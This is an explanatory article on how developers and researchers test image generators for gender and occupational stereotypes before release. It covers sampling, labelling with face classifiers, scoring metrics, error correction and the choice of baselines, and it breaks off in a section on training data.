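# Testing image generators for gender and occupational stereotypes before release

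## What is bias testing of an image generator before release?

An image generator is an AI system that turns a text prompt, and sometimes an input image, into a new image. Suppose a user types "a portrait of a lawyer". The prompt doesn't specify the lawyer's gender, but if the portrait is realistic, most viewers will judge the figure to be a man or a woman by its face, hair and clothes. The generator therefore supplies a gender. Bias testing before release means finding out which gender it supplies, for which prompts and how often, while the developer can still act on the results.

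Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, pointed out that any description of reasonable length omits most of what a picture has to show. For example, "a monkey cutting a cake" implies a knife without mentioning it. Gender is another detail a description can omit. Adding a knife does no harm, but they warned that filling in missing details also risks perpetuating stereotypes, the widely shared beliefs about what men and women are like and what work they do. In bias testing, an under-specified prompt, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", asks for a person without stating gender or other demographic traits.

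### Where the gender comes from

Developers train image generators on very large collections of captioned images. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) notes that much of this material comes from the web and can carry the web's imbalances. The model learns to associate things that tend to appear together. If most pictures captioned "lawyer" show men in suits, the model will tend to generate a man in a suit when asked for a lawyer.

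Many image generators are diffusion models, which *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) briefly explains. During training, developers add random noise to images, and a neural network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image and its caption. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. The paper examines a version of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available models, that takes 28 steps.

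Details that the prompt leaves out settle at different points during generation. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from the network's internal activity partway through. At step 6, its answers about layout and viewpoint were already nearly as good as they would get, while its answers about clothing and hair improved a good deal after that. Gender seems able to settle early. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) guided the first steps with one gender word and then switched to the other. In some cases, only about half the finished images showed the second gender.

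Not every image generator uses diffusion. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the generator built into GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning it produces an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. Both designs involve randomness, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time.

A single picture can't show whether a generator is biased, because bias lies in the proportions over many images. If a generator draws women for 30% of its lawyers, a user who asks for four portraits will get four men about one time in four. Even a perfectly balanced generator will return four lawyers of the same gender one time in eight. Testers therefore send the same prompt many times. OpenAI sampled each prompt 20 times for GPT-4o. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used 200 images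 per prompt. Twenty images will usually expose a generator that draws only men, but they leave an estimate of 30% uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. With 200 images, the margin is about six points.

Testers then sort the pictures by perceived gender, the gender that a human or automated labeller assigns to the figure. They use perceived gender because a generated figure has no gender identity. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, reviewed 36 papers and found only six that looked beyond the categories of man and woman. In most published results, therefore, a figure that viewers might read as neither is either labelled as a man or a woman or left out of the count.

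### The model and the product around it

People who use ChatGPT or Gemini rarely use the base model, which is the trained image model alone. They usually use a deployed system, which combines the base model with a chat model, filters, and any automatic rewriting of prompts. The base model and the deployed system can produce different images of lawyers from the same prompt.

When people used DALL·E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, through ChatGPT, the language model GPT-4 expanded a vague request into a detailed prompt before the image model received it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a report on the model's tests, limits and safeguards, gives the example of "a portrait of a veterinarian", which ChatGPT turned into several more detailed scenes. If GPT-4 adds that the veterinarian is a woman, a tester who sees only the final image can't tell whether the gender came from GPT-4 or the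 image model. OpenAI's outside testers used DALL·E 3 through both ChatGPT and the API, the interface for software developers. The safeguards sometimes differed between the two, and the results could differ too.

Later products add more steps between the prompt and the image. The "thinking mode" that OpenAI describes in its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) can search the web and reason about a basic prompt before producing the final image. A test result therefore means little unless readers know which system the testers used. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* was written for text systems but applies just as well here. It advises teams to test both the base model and the application, before and after adding safeguards, and to use the real product interface as much as possible.

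### Three failures under one name

"Gender bias" in this field covers at least three different things, and a generator can have one without the others.

The simplest kind of bias is showing too few women or too few men overall. Testers look for it with prompts that name no job, such as "a person". When Naik and Nushi tried this on two early models, men appeared in 70% of the images from DALL·E 2, but women appeared in 66% of those from the first version of Stable Diffusion.

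A generator may also sort gender by occupation. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of hospital jobs, all six models drew nurses only as women and surgeons mostly as men. Of the 32 papers on gender in the survey by Wan and colleagues, 23 dealt with occupations. Girrbach and colleagues found similar sorting beyond occupations when they ran 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about everyday life through five models. The models placed women mainly in scenes of care and men in technical or physical labour.

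Testers need both the overall gender split and the breakdown by prompt. The overall split can hide stereotyping by occupation. A generator that draws a hundred nurses, all women, and a hundred surgeons, all men, still produces 50% women. Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) notes that a prompt set with as many stereotypically feminine jobs as masculine ones can reward a biased model in this way. An overall skew toward one gender can also outweigh the stereotype. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a study of 8,000 images from four versions of Stable Diffusion, an automated labeller classed 57.6% of the figures in historically female occupations as men, whereas stereotyping alone would predict mostly women.

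An image generator that draws equal numbers of women and men in a job can still depict them differently. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) examined 602 pictures from DALL·E 3 and Ideogram and found that 72.9% of the women smiled, compared with 29.5% of the men. These figures pool all the images, so part of the gap could come from which jobs the women appeared in. Chakraborty and colleagues controlled for occupation by generating pairs of pictures with the same job and the same starting noise, changing only the word "man" to "woman". For example, the male veterinarian examines the dog, while the female one poses for the camera. They call this difference depiction bias and found it across several models and many occupations.

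Counting the men and women in the images cannot detect depiction bias, because the prompt has already specified the gender. Depiction bias also affects users who are trying to avoid a stereotype. For example, someone who asks for a woman engineer for a recruitment poster may get an image of a woman who isn't doing any engineering.

### When testing happens, and who does it

Developers organise this work in different ways, but the opportunities to test come in roughly the same order. The first is during training, when the team building the model can test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), automated and human evaluations ran continuously during and after training. Tests during training give the team quick, frequent feedback while it can still change the training in response to a bad result.

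A team that tunes a model against a familiar list of prompts may improve its results on those prompts and little else. To address this, Google ran a second set of internal tests on Imagen 3, which it calls assurance evaluations. A group outside the development team writes and runs these tests, keeps the prompts out of training, and reports only the main findings back to the developers. One test used 100 images for each of 140 professions.

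Companies can also use outside testers before launch. OpenAI first tested GPT-4o's image generation internally, then brought in vetted outsiders from its own network of testers and from the data company Scale AI. For Imagen 3, Google paid independent groups from universities, civil society and business to design their own tests and write their own reports. Google's experts were available to discuss methods and findings.

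A limited preview provides ordinary requests in bulk, which hired testers cannot. OpenAI gave a small number of users an early version of DALL·E 3 and analysed more than 100,000 requests. The people in the resulting pictures tended to be white, young and female. Someone worried that the generator would show lawyers as men would not have predicted the skew toward women. OpenAI responded by changing how ChatGPT rewrote prompts, which is much easier at that late stage than another round of training.

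After the tests, someone has to decide whether to launch the generator. At Google DeepMind, a Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the evidence on Imagen 3, and separate reviews covered the products that would contain it. Google cautioned that those products might perform differently from the configuration it had tested.

Monitoring takes over after launch, but the kind that developers describe most fully is meant to catch breaches of content policy, not stereotypes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes automated checks of prompts, uploaded images and finished pictures, along with further monitoring both live and offline. Each check on a finished picture covers only that picture. Because a portrait of a male lawyer breaks no rule, a filter could pass a thousand portraits of lawyers that all show men, and someone would have to count across the images to notice the pattern.

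### Measurement and red-teaming

In counting, the tester runs each prompt in a fixed set many times and estimates how often something happens. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures, by people or programs, and is useful for finding failures that nobody has listed. The term comes from security work, where red teams play the attacker. Gender stereotypes mostly don't require an attacker, because an innocent prompt is enough to produce them.

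*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes an operation in which Microsoft's AI Red Team played an average user and wrote prompts about people in common situations. One prompt asked for a secretary talking to a boss in a conference room, with the secretary standing and the boss sitting. A standard list of single occupations would contain "secretary" and perhaps "boss", but not both in one scene, where the generator has to assign each role to a different person. The team thinks harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone gets it deliberately.

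Programs can also search for biased prompts. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025), a model generates prompts to find those that push a generator toward one gender. Some of the prompts it found had nothing to do with jobs and contained details that few people writing a test by hand would have thought to include. In two of the scenes, the place had no effect on gender, but "pink", "child" and the act of reading made the figures more likely to be girls or women.

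A red team finds examples of a harm, which don't show how often it occurs. Microsoft's guidance warns readers not to take specific cases as a measure of how widespread a harm is. Bullwinkel and colleagues make the same point about their own work, noting that a prompt that has produced one bad image may do so nearly always or almost never. In the secretary operation, they therefore sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the genders by hand. This was a small measurement within a red-team exercise, so the boundary between red teaming and measurement is not sharp in practice.

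Measurement gives a rate, but only for failures that somebody has already thought to list, so measurement and red teaming depend on each other. At Microsoft, the red team hands an issue to a separate measurement team, which assesses how serious it is. OpenAI turned thousands of its outside testers' conversations about GPT-4o images into repeatable automated tests. Those tests scored forbidden content and needless refusals, but the gender figures came from a different set of under-specified prompts about individuals and groups. A scene found by a tester, such as a standing secretary and a seated boss, would have counted in the gender figures only if someone had added it to that second set.

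## How is gender stereotyping in generated images measured?

In a test that counts genders, the tester writes prompts, generates many images from each one, labels the perceived gender of the figures, turns the labels into scores, and estimates how much chance and labelling mistakes could have changed the scores. Most problems come from the labelling, because a poor labelling tool can make an even split look like a large majority of men.

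### Choosing jobs and wording

Most tests begin with a list of occupations. For an early test, Cho, Zala and Bansal put each of 83 jobs into the phrase "a person who works as a/an ..." (*Supplementary Materials for DALL-EVAL*). Girrbach and colleagues used all 575 occupations from a US government list. A shorter list can work if it has the right mix of jobs. *Newer Is Not Fairer* covers only 20, ten historically male and ten historically female, but they include scientist and cleaner, whose US workforces are close to even.

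Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, used 25 stereotypically male jobs, 25 stereotypically female jobs and 25 with no strong association, then checked this classification against labour statistics. The last group shows which gender a generator produces by default. Contreras kept the full prompt set private so that developers couldn't tune their models to it, but this also means nobody else can repeat the test exactly.

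Some tests cover more than jobs. *INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a fairness test built at TikTok, covers six subjects, with prompts such as "a thief", "a Harvard student" and "an attractive person". The researchers wrote the prompts with a working group of companies, academics and other specialists, run by the non-profit Aspen Institute.

Researchers also vary the wording around the job. *Newer Is Not Fairer* uses five templates, including "a photo of a ...", "a headshot of a ..." and "a professional photograph of a ... at work". Girrbach and colleagues changed only the opening words, from "a person" to "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague", and generated 40 images with each. None of these openings produced a significant skew toward men or women.

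Wording that adds a setting is riskier. If a generator associates garages with men, a prompt about a mechanic in a garage measures that association as well as any association with the job. Every prompt Contreras used describes the person at work and briefly mentions tools, a place or a task. Amplification means output that is skewed in the same direction as the baseline, but more strongly. Girrbach and colleagues cite evidence that some of the amplification in earlier studies may come from how testers wrote their prompts.

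### Deciding which pictures count

Some generated pictures can't be used to measure gender stereotyping. Girrbach and colleagues generated 3,217,000 images and dropped those that showed no person, nobody whose gender was clear, or both a man and a woman. They also dropped any prompt left with fewer than 100 of its 200 images. This left about 71% of the pictures. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) describes a stricter rule, which keeps only pictures with a single detectable face.

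These rules are sensible, but the pictures they exclude aren't a random sample. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) prompted eight models for portraits of people showing different emotions. For one version of Stable Diffusion, the face detector rejected 0.5% of the neutral portraits and 20.7% of the fearful ones. Several models tended to draw frightened people with their hands over their faces. In a test of jobs, surgeons' masks and welders' helmets could also cause the detector to reject pictures. If most of the people with hidden faces are men, discarding those pictures makes the generator look more balanced than it is.

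Refusals cause a similar problem. Amazon's Titan generator refused nine of Contreras's 75 prompts, mostly those for authority figures. Men appeared in 48.5% of the pictures it produced. If all nine refused prompts had returned men, the figure would have been about 55%.

### Labelling perceived gender

*Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 38 ways recent studies measured gender bias in generated images. Of these methods, 28 start by giving each figure a gender label, and only two of those rely on human labellers.

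Human judgment is the natural standard because the test is about what viewers perceive. But human raters are slow and expensive, so most researchers use software for most of the work and have people check a sample. These checks are often limited. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, one author checked 50 of the 8,100 images. Contreras used one rater for 140 images, and Cho and colleagues also used one. With a single rater, researchers can't measure how often people disagree.

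Testers use roughly three kinds of software to label gender in generated images. Face classifiers such as DeepFace and FairFace find a face and assign it a gender. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, can compare the picture with a description of a man and a description of a woman, and the tester uses the better match as the label. Multimodal language models can answer a written question about the person's gender, and the tester can allow "unclear" as an answer.

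In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) ran three face classifiers on faces from two versions of Stable Diffusion. Each prompt named a gender, so they could check the classifiers' answers against it. The results below are for prompts that named only race and gender.

| Classifier | Source of the faces | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
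| DeepFace | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51.1% | 99.6% |
| DeepFace | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 76.5% | 100% |
| InsightFace | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 80.9% | 87.5% |
| InsightFace | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 83.0% | 89.8% |
| FairFace | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 96.8% | 98.9% |
| FairFace | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 99.8% | 100% |

DeepFace recognised only slightly more than half of the older model's women as women. FairFace agreed with the prompt on 96.8% of the same faces, so most of the misses must be DeepFace's errors rather than cases where the generator drew a man. DeepFace did especially badly on Black women, recognising 32.5% of those from the older model. It recognised only 9.7% of those from the newer model when the prompt described the woman as "unhappy".

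DeepFace did better in other checks. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports gender accuracy of 93% for DeepFace, 99.7% for FairFace and 99.9% for CLIP on images with known demographics. But Cho and colleagues measured 65.8% for one version of CLIP on a set of real faces, against 82.4% for BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures. An accuracy figure therefore applies to a particular version of the software and a particular kind of picture, and may not hold in another test.

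FairFace has the best record of the three face classifiers. Wei and colleagues found that it recognised at least 97% of generated women for every emotion they tested. Most of this evidence comes from portraits, though, and a woman in a hard hat on a busy building site is harder to label.

Scenes with two people are even harder to label, because the labeller has to work out who is who. *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024) had crowdworkers label both people in each image, then compared their labels with those from two automatic tools. FairFace matched the crowdworkers well, but BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, had almost no agreement with them. A tester counting how often images show a male boss with a female secretary would need to check any software's labels by hand before relying on them.

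Multimodal language models look promising for labeling gender in images, but the background can influence their labels. For example, a model that sees the whole image might label a person as a man because the person is standing next to a truck. Girrbach and colleagues therefore cropped each image to show only one person before labeling, and found near-perfect agreement with human labels. Contreras used a language model as a judge, and it agreed with the human rater on 135 of 140 images. Most disagreements involved figures with obscured faces, whose gender the human was more willing to guess. Contreras asked only whether the figure was a man, so any figure the judge didn't label as a man was counted as a woman.

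### Turning labels into scores

For each prompt, let *p* be the share of its labelled images that show women. Four common scores follow from the labels:

- **Pooled share** = images showing women, over all prompts ÷ all labelled images
- **Homogeneous output rate** = number of prompts where *p* is 0 or 1 ÷ number of prompts
- **Shannon entropy of one prompt** = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*), taken as 0 when *p* is 0 or 1
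- **Gap from a baseline** = *p* − *b*, where *b* is the share of women that the tester has chosen as the comparison for that job

Entropy measures how evenly a prompt's images are split between genders. An even split scores 1, and a prompt that returns only one gender scores 0. The score falls slowly at first, so an 80:20 split still scores 0.72, and a 90:10 split scores 0.47. Testers usually average the scores over all the prompts.

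A hypothetical example shows why the choice of score matters. Three models each generate 100 images for each of ten jobs. Model A shows equal numbers of women and men in every job. Model B shows only women in five jobs, such as nursing, and only men in the other five, such as engineering. Model C does the reverse. Suppose women make up 80% of the workforce in the first five jobs and 20% in the other five, and the tester uses those shares as the baseline.

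| Model | Pooled share of women | Homogeneous output rate | Mean entropy | Mean gap | Mean size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: even in every job | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 30 points |
| B: follows the stereotype | 50% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 20 points |
| C: reverses the stereotype | 50% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 80 points |

The pooled share is the same for all three models. Entropy and the homogeneous output rate separate A from B and C, but they don't separate B from C because they don't measure which gender dominates. The mean gap doesn't help either, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. B, for example, is 20 points too high in five jobs and 20 points too low in the other five. Averaging the absolute gaps avoids this problem and shows how far C is from the baseline. Because the score depends on that baseline, it also ranks B ahead of A, which may be the wrong order for someone who thinks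 a generator should be even in every job.

To measure stereotyping, a tester therefore has to look at each job and the direction of its skew. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports an "amplification gap" for each job, but the name can be misleading. Women are 74% of teachers in the paper's workforce data but 17% of the teachers in Stable Diffusion 2.1's images. The gap is 57 points, but the model reversed the real skew instead of amplifying it.

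The catalogue by Luna and colleagues contains more elaborate measures, such as mean absolute deviation and total variation distance. With only two categories and an even split as the target, both reduce to how far *p* is from one half, so they add no information to a plain percentage.

An entropy score is also easier to interpret if the reader knows whether the tester computed it for each prompt or over all the images together. In its 2025 tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI reported 21% women for prompts about individuals and an entropy of 0.27. A pooled share of 21% would give an entropy of about 0.74, so the lower figure makes sense only as an average over prompts. This suggests that many prompts returned nearly all men or nearly all women.

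Some testers add a pass mark. Jin and colleagues allow the rates for two groups to differ by a set tolerance, and give 0.2 as the tolerance for a rule that one group's rate should be at least 80% of the other's. However, a generator with rates of 60% and 40% would meet the tolerance, because the rates differ by 0.2, but fail the 80% rule, because 40 is only two thirds of 60.

### How much could be chance?

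If 10% of the plumbers a model draws are women, the chance that 20 images all show men is 0.9^20, or about 12%. So about one time in eight, the test would record plumbers as homogeneous even though the model sometimes draws women. A result of 20 men in 20 images is compatible with a true share of women as high as about 14%.

The homogeneous output rate therefore depends on how many images the tester generates. With five images per job, the same plumbers would all be male 59% of the time. With 100 images, this would almost never happen. Two developers can't compare their rates unless they used the same number of images per prompt. OpenAI's results, from 20 images per prompt, are therefore hard to compare with those for Imagen 3. Google defines a homogeneous prompt as one where all the generated images fall into one category, but doesn't say alongside the definition how many images it generates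 per prompt.

Prompts for groups make it very easy to get a high complementary score, which is the frequency of heterogeneous outputs. Twenty pictures of "three construction workers" contain 60 figures. If each figure counts separately and has a 10% chance of being a woman, the set will include at least one woman 99.8% of the time. A near-perfect score on group prompts is therefore weak evidence of balance.

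One image per prompt is too few for any per-prompt score. Each prompt can show only one gender, so its entropy is always 0. Contreras generated one image per prompt from each model, which is enough to estimate the share of men across 25 male-stereotyped jobs but can't show whether a model ever varies the gender of its electricians.

Researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. With 100 images per job, *Newer Is Not Fairer* has a margin of error of up to 9.8 percentage points either way. Of its 80 combinations of job and model, 16 were too close to an even split to tell which gender the model generates more often. Testing many jobs also produces false alarms. If a tester checks 20 balanced jobs at the usual 5% threshold, on average one will look biased. *Newer Is Not Fairer* adjusts its significance tests for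 this.

For scores with no simple formula, researchers often use a bootstrap. They draw random samples from their images, with repeats allowed, recompute the score for each sample, and see how much it varies. Wei and colleagues used a bootstrap to check that 1,000 images per model and emotion were enough.

These margins cover only random variation in the generated images. *Newer Is Not Fairer* gives a margin of about 1.8 percentage points for each model's overall share of men, based on 2,000 images. Choosing a different set of twenty jobs could easily have changed that share by more.

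Random variation can also look like an effect of wording. *Newer Is Not Fairer* measures sensitivity to wording as the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the male percentage over the five templates. The average is 9.6 points for the oldest model and 13.3 for the newest, which the paper reports as growing sensitivity. But each template has only 20 images per job. If a model draws men and women equally often for a job, sampling noise alone gives a spread of about 11 points. The noise is smaller for jobs drawn mostly as one gender, so a model that becomes more balanced will tend to look more sensitive. The researchers reused the same 20 random starting points for every prompt, which may cancel some of the noise. Still, the reported increase is weak evidence that newer models are more sensitive to wording.

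### What labelling errors do to the scores

Using more images reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct for a labeller that misreads one gender more often than the other. Suppose a generator produces 50 pictures of women and 50 of men, and the labeller reads 30% of the women as men and 2% of the men as women. It would label 15 women as men and one man as a woman, so the tester would report 36% women instead of 50%.

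If the tester knows both error rates, the correction is simple:

true share = (reported share − rate of men read as women) ÷ (1 − rate of women read as men − rate of men read as women)

Here that gives (0.36 − 0.02) ÷ 0.68, or 50%. But the error rates vary between generators. If two versions of Stable Diffusion both drew 50% women, a tester using DeepFace would report about 26% for version 2.1 and 38% for version 3.5, based on the error rates that Doh and colleagues measured. The newer version would seem to have improved by 12 percentage points even though both draw the same share of women.

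*Newer Is Not Fairer*, which used DeepFace to compare versions of Stable Diffusion, argues that only an implausibly large and one-sided error could explain its overall figure of 76.4% men. Doh and colleagues found such an error on faces from one of the same models. If the error rates they found applied to this study, the share of women in Stable Diffusion 2.1's images would be about 44% rather than 23%.

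The error rates from Doh and colleagues probably don't apply in full. One author's hand check agreed with DeepFace on 48 of 50 images, whereas errors that large should have produced about ten disagreements. Doh and colleagues also used tightly cropped faces, split equally between Asian, Black and White people, which may have been harder to label. But a sample of 50 is too small to rule out a lower error rate that still matters. The 57.6% share of men in historically female jobs is the result most likely to be wrong. If DeepFace missed about 24% of the women, as it did on faces from version 3.5, women would make up about 55% of the people in those jobs, though the images overall would still skew toward men.

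Labelling errors can also make a generator look more varied than it is. Suppose it draws only women as nurses, and the labeller classifies 30% of women as men. Among 20 nurses, the labeller will almost certainly classify at least one as a man, so the prompt counts as heterogeneous. The measured entropy is around 0.88, but the true value is 0. Even with a 2% error rate on men, there is a one in three chance that at least one of 20 pictures of men will be labelled as a woman. A tester who relies on the homogeneous output rate should check by eye any single image labelled differently from the rest of its set.

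Classification errors most distort the counts of rare groups. *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) compares CLIP's labels with DeepFace's on 140 generated doctors and takes their 84% agreement as a sign that CLIP was largely unbiased. But DeepFace labeled 13 of the doctors as women (9%), while CLIP labeled roughly 33 (about 24%). Since DeepFace is known to miss women, some of CLIP's extra ones may well have been correct. Agreement on the many obvious men hides the disagreement over the few women, so a validation should give error rates for women and men separately.

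### Measuring without gender labels

Some researchers object to labelling gender at all. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues argue in *Stable Bias* that nobody can tell a person's gender from their appearance, and that fixed categories can do harm when they pass from datasets into other models. Researchers who use two categories mostly accept the first point. Girrbach and colleagues reply that a generated figure isn't a real person whom a label could misidentify, and that current generators don't produce distinct features that clearly indicate a non-binary person. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* excludes non-binary people because guessing from looks who is non-binary risks misrepresenting a marginalised group.

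Whichever side a tester takes, it costs little to report how many figures the labellers found unclear instead of dropping them.

Luccioni and colleagues went further and built a test that gives no figure a gender label. It works by comparing pictures with other pictures:

1. They combined four gender phrases ("man", "woman", "non-binary person" and plain "person") with 17 ethnicity phrases, one of them left blank, to make 68 prompts of the form "Photo portrait of a ... at work". Three generators produced 2,040 reference images from these prompts.
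2. A neural network turned each image into an embedding, a list of numbers placed so that similar-looking people sit close together.
3. A clustering program sorted the reference images into 24 groups by similarity, without seeing the prompts.
4. The researchers then generated portraits for 146 professions and matched each portrait to one of the 24 groups.

The resulting profile of each profession shows how its portraits are distributed among the groups of reference images. One group, made up mostly of reference images from prompts for White men or for people of unstated gender, received 40.1% of all the profession portraits. For "laboratory technician", DALL·E 2's portraits were assigned to that group about twice as often as Stable Diffusion's. Because the reference prompts vary both gender and ethnicity, the method can also detect disparities involving combinations of the two, such as a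 shortage of figures who resemble the reference images of Black women.

The method's groups don't correspond neatly to genders. Several contain images from both "woman" and "non-binary person" prompts, so a tester can't calculate the percentage of women or the entropy of gender for each job. To compare the generators with workforce data, Luccioni and colleagues added up the groups in which "woman" was one of the two most common gender phrases. The result is close to a two-way gender label, but with a less precise boundary.

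The reference images also reflect the generators' own stereotypes. If a generator gives nearly every "woman" long hair and make-up, a short-haired woman engineer may be put in a group made up mostly of men. There are also no correct labels to check against, so a tester can't calculate an error rate and correct for it, as one can with FairFace. The method is better suited to comparing generators than to measuring how many women a generator draws.

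### Searching for biases that nobody listed

In all of these tests, someone has to choose the jobs and the trait in advance. Open-ended methods let software make part of that choice. The prompt search described earlier looks for prompts that push a generator toward one gender. TIBET and OpenBias look for traits that might be skewed, which can include gender, age, clothing or setting.

TIBET uses a language model to suggest ways in which the images for a prompt could be biased. The language model then writes counterfactual prompts, which are copies of the original with one trait specified, such as "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" for "a doctor". A model that answers questions about images describes each set. If the images for "a doctor" closely match those for "a male doctor", the generator has been depicting doctors as men. Luna and colleagues list the resulting score as a mean absolute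 deviation between the original and counterfactual images.

OpenBias starts with a collection of ordinary captions and uses a language model to identify possible biases and write a question to detect each one, such as "What is the person's gender?" A question-answering model then answers the questions for each generated picture. The score uses entropy to measure how lopsided the answers are.

BiasPainter tests image-editing systems by giving them a photograph of a person and a neutral instruction, such as to turn the person into a lawyer, and checking whether the perceived gender, race or age changes. The original photograph is the comparison, so the tester doesn't need workforce statistics. If the lawyer instruction often makes women look like men but rarely makes men look like women, the job title is the likely cause.

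These tools widen the search, but they still depend on automatic labels. A question-answering model that fails on pictures of two people, as BLIP did, will fail in the same way inside a discovery tool. The language model that proposes the biases can also miss one that was absent from its training text. Any surprising finding therefore needs a fresh count, with labels that people have checked.

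## What gender balance should a generator be tested against?

If a test finds that women appear in 30% of a generator's pictures of doctors, whether that is too few depends on the baseline. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* and found two rival baselines for who appears in the pictures: equal numbers in every job, and real-world statistics. They also found that most studies don't specify how far a generator may stray from its baseline before it fails. To decide whether a generator passes, a tester has to choose both a baseline and a tolerance.

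Doctors are a good example because their gender balance varies so much between countries. Women make up 39% of US doctors, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited in Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it*. The OECD puts the share at over 70% in Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania but around 25% in Japan and South Korea.

The table compares an output of 30% women with each candidate baseline, allowing a gap of up to 10 percentage points. The figures marked "assumed" are invented for the example.

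| Baseline | Women among doctors | Gap for an output of 30% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 50% | 20 points too low | Fail |
| US workforce | 39% | 9 points too low | Pass |
| Baltic workforces | over 70% | over 40 points too low | Fail |
| Japanese or South Korean workforce | about 25% | about 5 points too high | Pass |
| Training images | 45% (assumed) | 15 points too low | Fail |
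| Image search | 35% (assumed) | 5 points too low | Pass |
| User's own target | 60% (assumed) | 30 points too low | Fail |
| Variety, with no set share | none | none | Pass, if 20 images need only include both genders |

The choice of country affects which bias the test finds, as well as whether the generator passes. This generator exaggerates the male majority in the US workforce, understates the one in Japan's, and turns Lithuania's female majority into a male one. The result also depends on the tolerance. Naik and Nushi counted how many jobs came within five points of US labour statistics, and under that rule the generator would fail in the US as well. Only eight of their 43 jobs met it for DALL·E 2, and seven for Stable Diffusion.

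### Equal numbers or the real workforce

Parity, meaning equal numbers of men and women, is the easiest baseline to apply. It needs no statistics, never goes out of date and is the same in every country. It also means that engineers are not male by default, so nobody has to ask specifically for a woman to see one. For a prompt such as "a person", parity also roughly matches the real population.

Many jobs are far from gender parity. Women are 4% of US construction labourers in the figures used by *Newer Is Not Fairer*, so a generator that showed equal numbers of men and women would show more than ten times the real share of women. Someone illustrating an article about how few women work on building sites would get pictures that contradict the article. Smith and colleagues also criticise automated audits for often adopting parity without justifying it.

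Workforce statistics avoid this problem, and they give a developer an outside figure to point to when someone accuses it of choosing a balance for political reasons. But the figure depends on which official job category the developer matches to the prompt. *Newer Is Not Fairer* used a weighted average of 46% female for "cleaner", which could mean janitors, who are about 29% female in the US, or maids and housekeepers, who are about 89% female. Women appeared in 8% to 20% of the models' pictures, which is too few on any of these figures, but the shortfall could be anywhere from 9 to 81 percentage points. "Scientist" is also ambiguous, since women are about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists.

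A generator can also match the workforce and still look very stereotyped. *The Digital Mirror* sorted jobs into five bands by the share of women who do them in Finland, and the share of women in Ideogram's pictures fell in the right band every time. Women appeared in 98.3% of its pictures for the most female jobs and 7.6% for the most male ones. Ideogram passes a test against the Finnish workforce but badly fails one that expects equal numbers of men and women. DALL·E 3 fails both tests because it drew women in only 3.2% of the pictures for jobs that Finnish men and women do in similar numbers.

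Choosing parity or workforce data as the baseline can reverse a model's ranking. Of the 13 models that Contreras tested, Amazon's Nova Canvas came closest to parity. It drew men in 64% of the pictures for stereotypically male jobs and 37.5% for stereotypically female ones, compared with US workforce averages of about 81% and 17%. Those two gaps add up to more than any other model's, but with about 25 pictures per group, the difference between Nova Canvas and the model next furthest from the workforce could easily be chance. Switching from US to global labour data made less difference, reducing the models' average excess of men in stereotypically male jobs from 11.9 points to 8.5.

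Statistics differ between countries, so one response is to use those for the user's location. OpenAI has named more localised results as an eventual goal for under-specified prompts. Adobe's *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI* describes using local statistics for ethnicity and skin tone in Firefly, its image generator, so that a prompt like "woman" gives results that resemble the local population.

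Local defaults still draw complaints. In *Alle Fotos mit Personen enthalten zumeist farbige Menschen*, a post on Adobe's support forum, a white user in Europe (itsf999, 2025) complained that group pictures showed mostly people of colour, although nearly all of the user's customers were white. The accepted answer was that Firefly goes by location. For gender, a local default would show women as a quarter of the doctors in Seoul and most of the doctors in Vilnius. That would be accurate, but users in the countries with the fewest women doctors would see the fewest pictures of them. A designer in Seoul working for an American hospital would also get the wrong balance.

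### The training data and the amplification paradox

Comparing a generator's images with its training images shows only whether the model added a skew or learned one that was already there. Developers need to know this because the remedies differ. Outsiders can rarely find out, since companies often keep their training data private.

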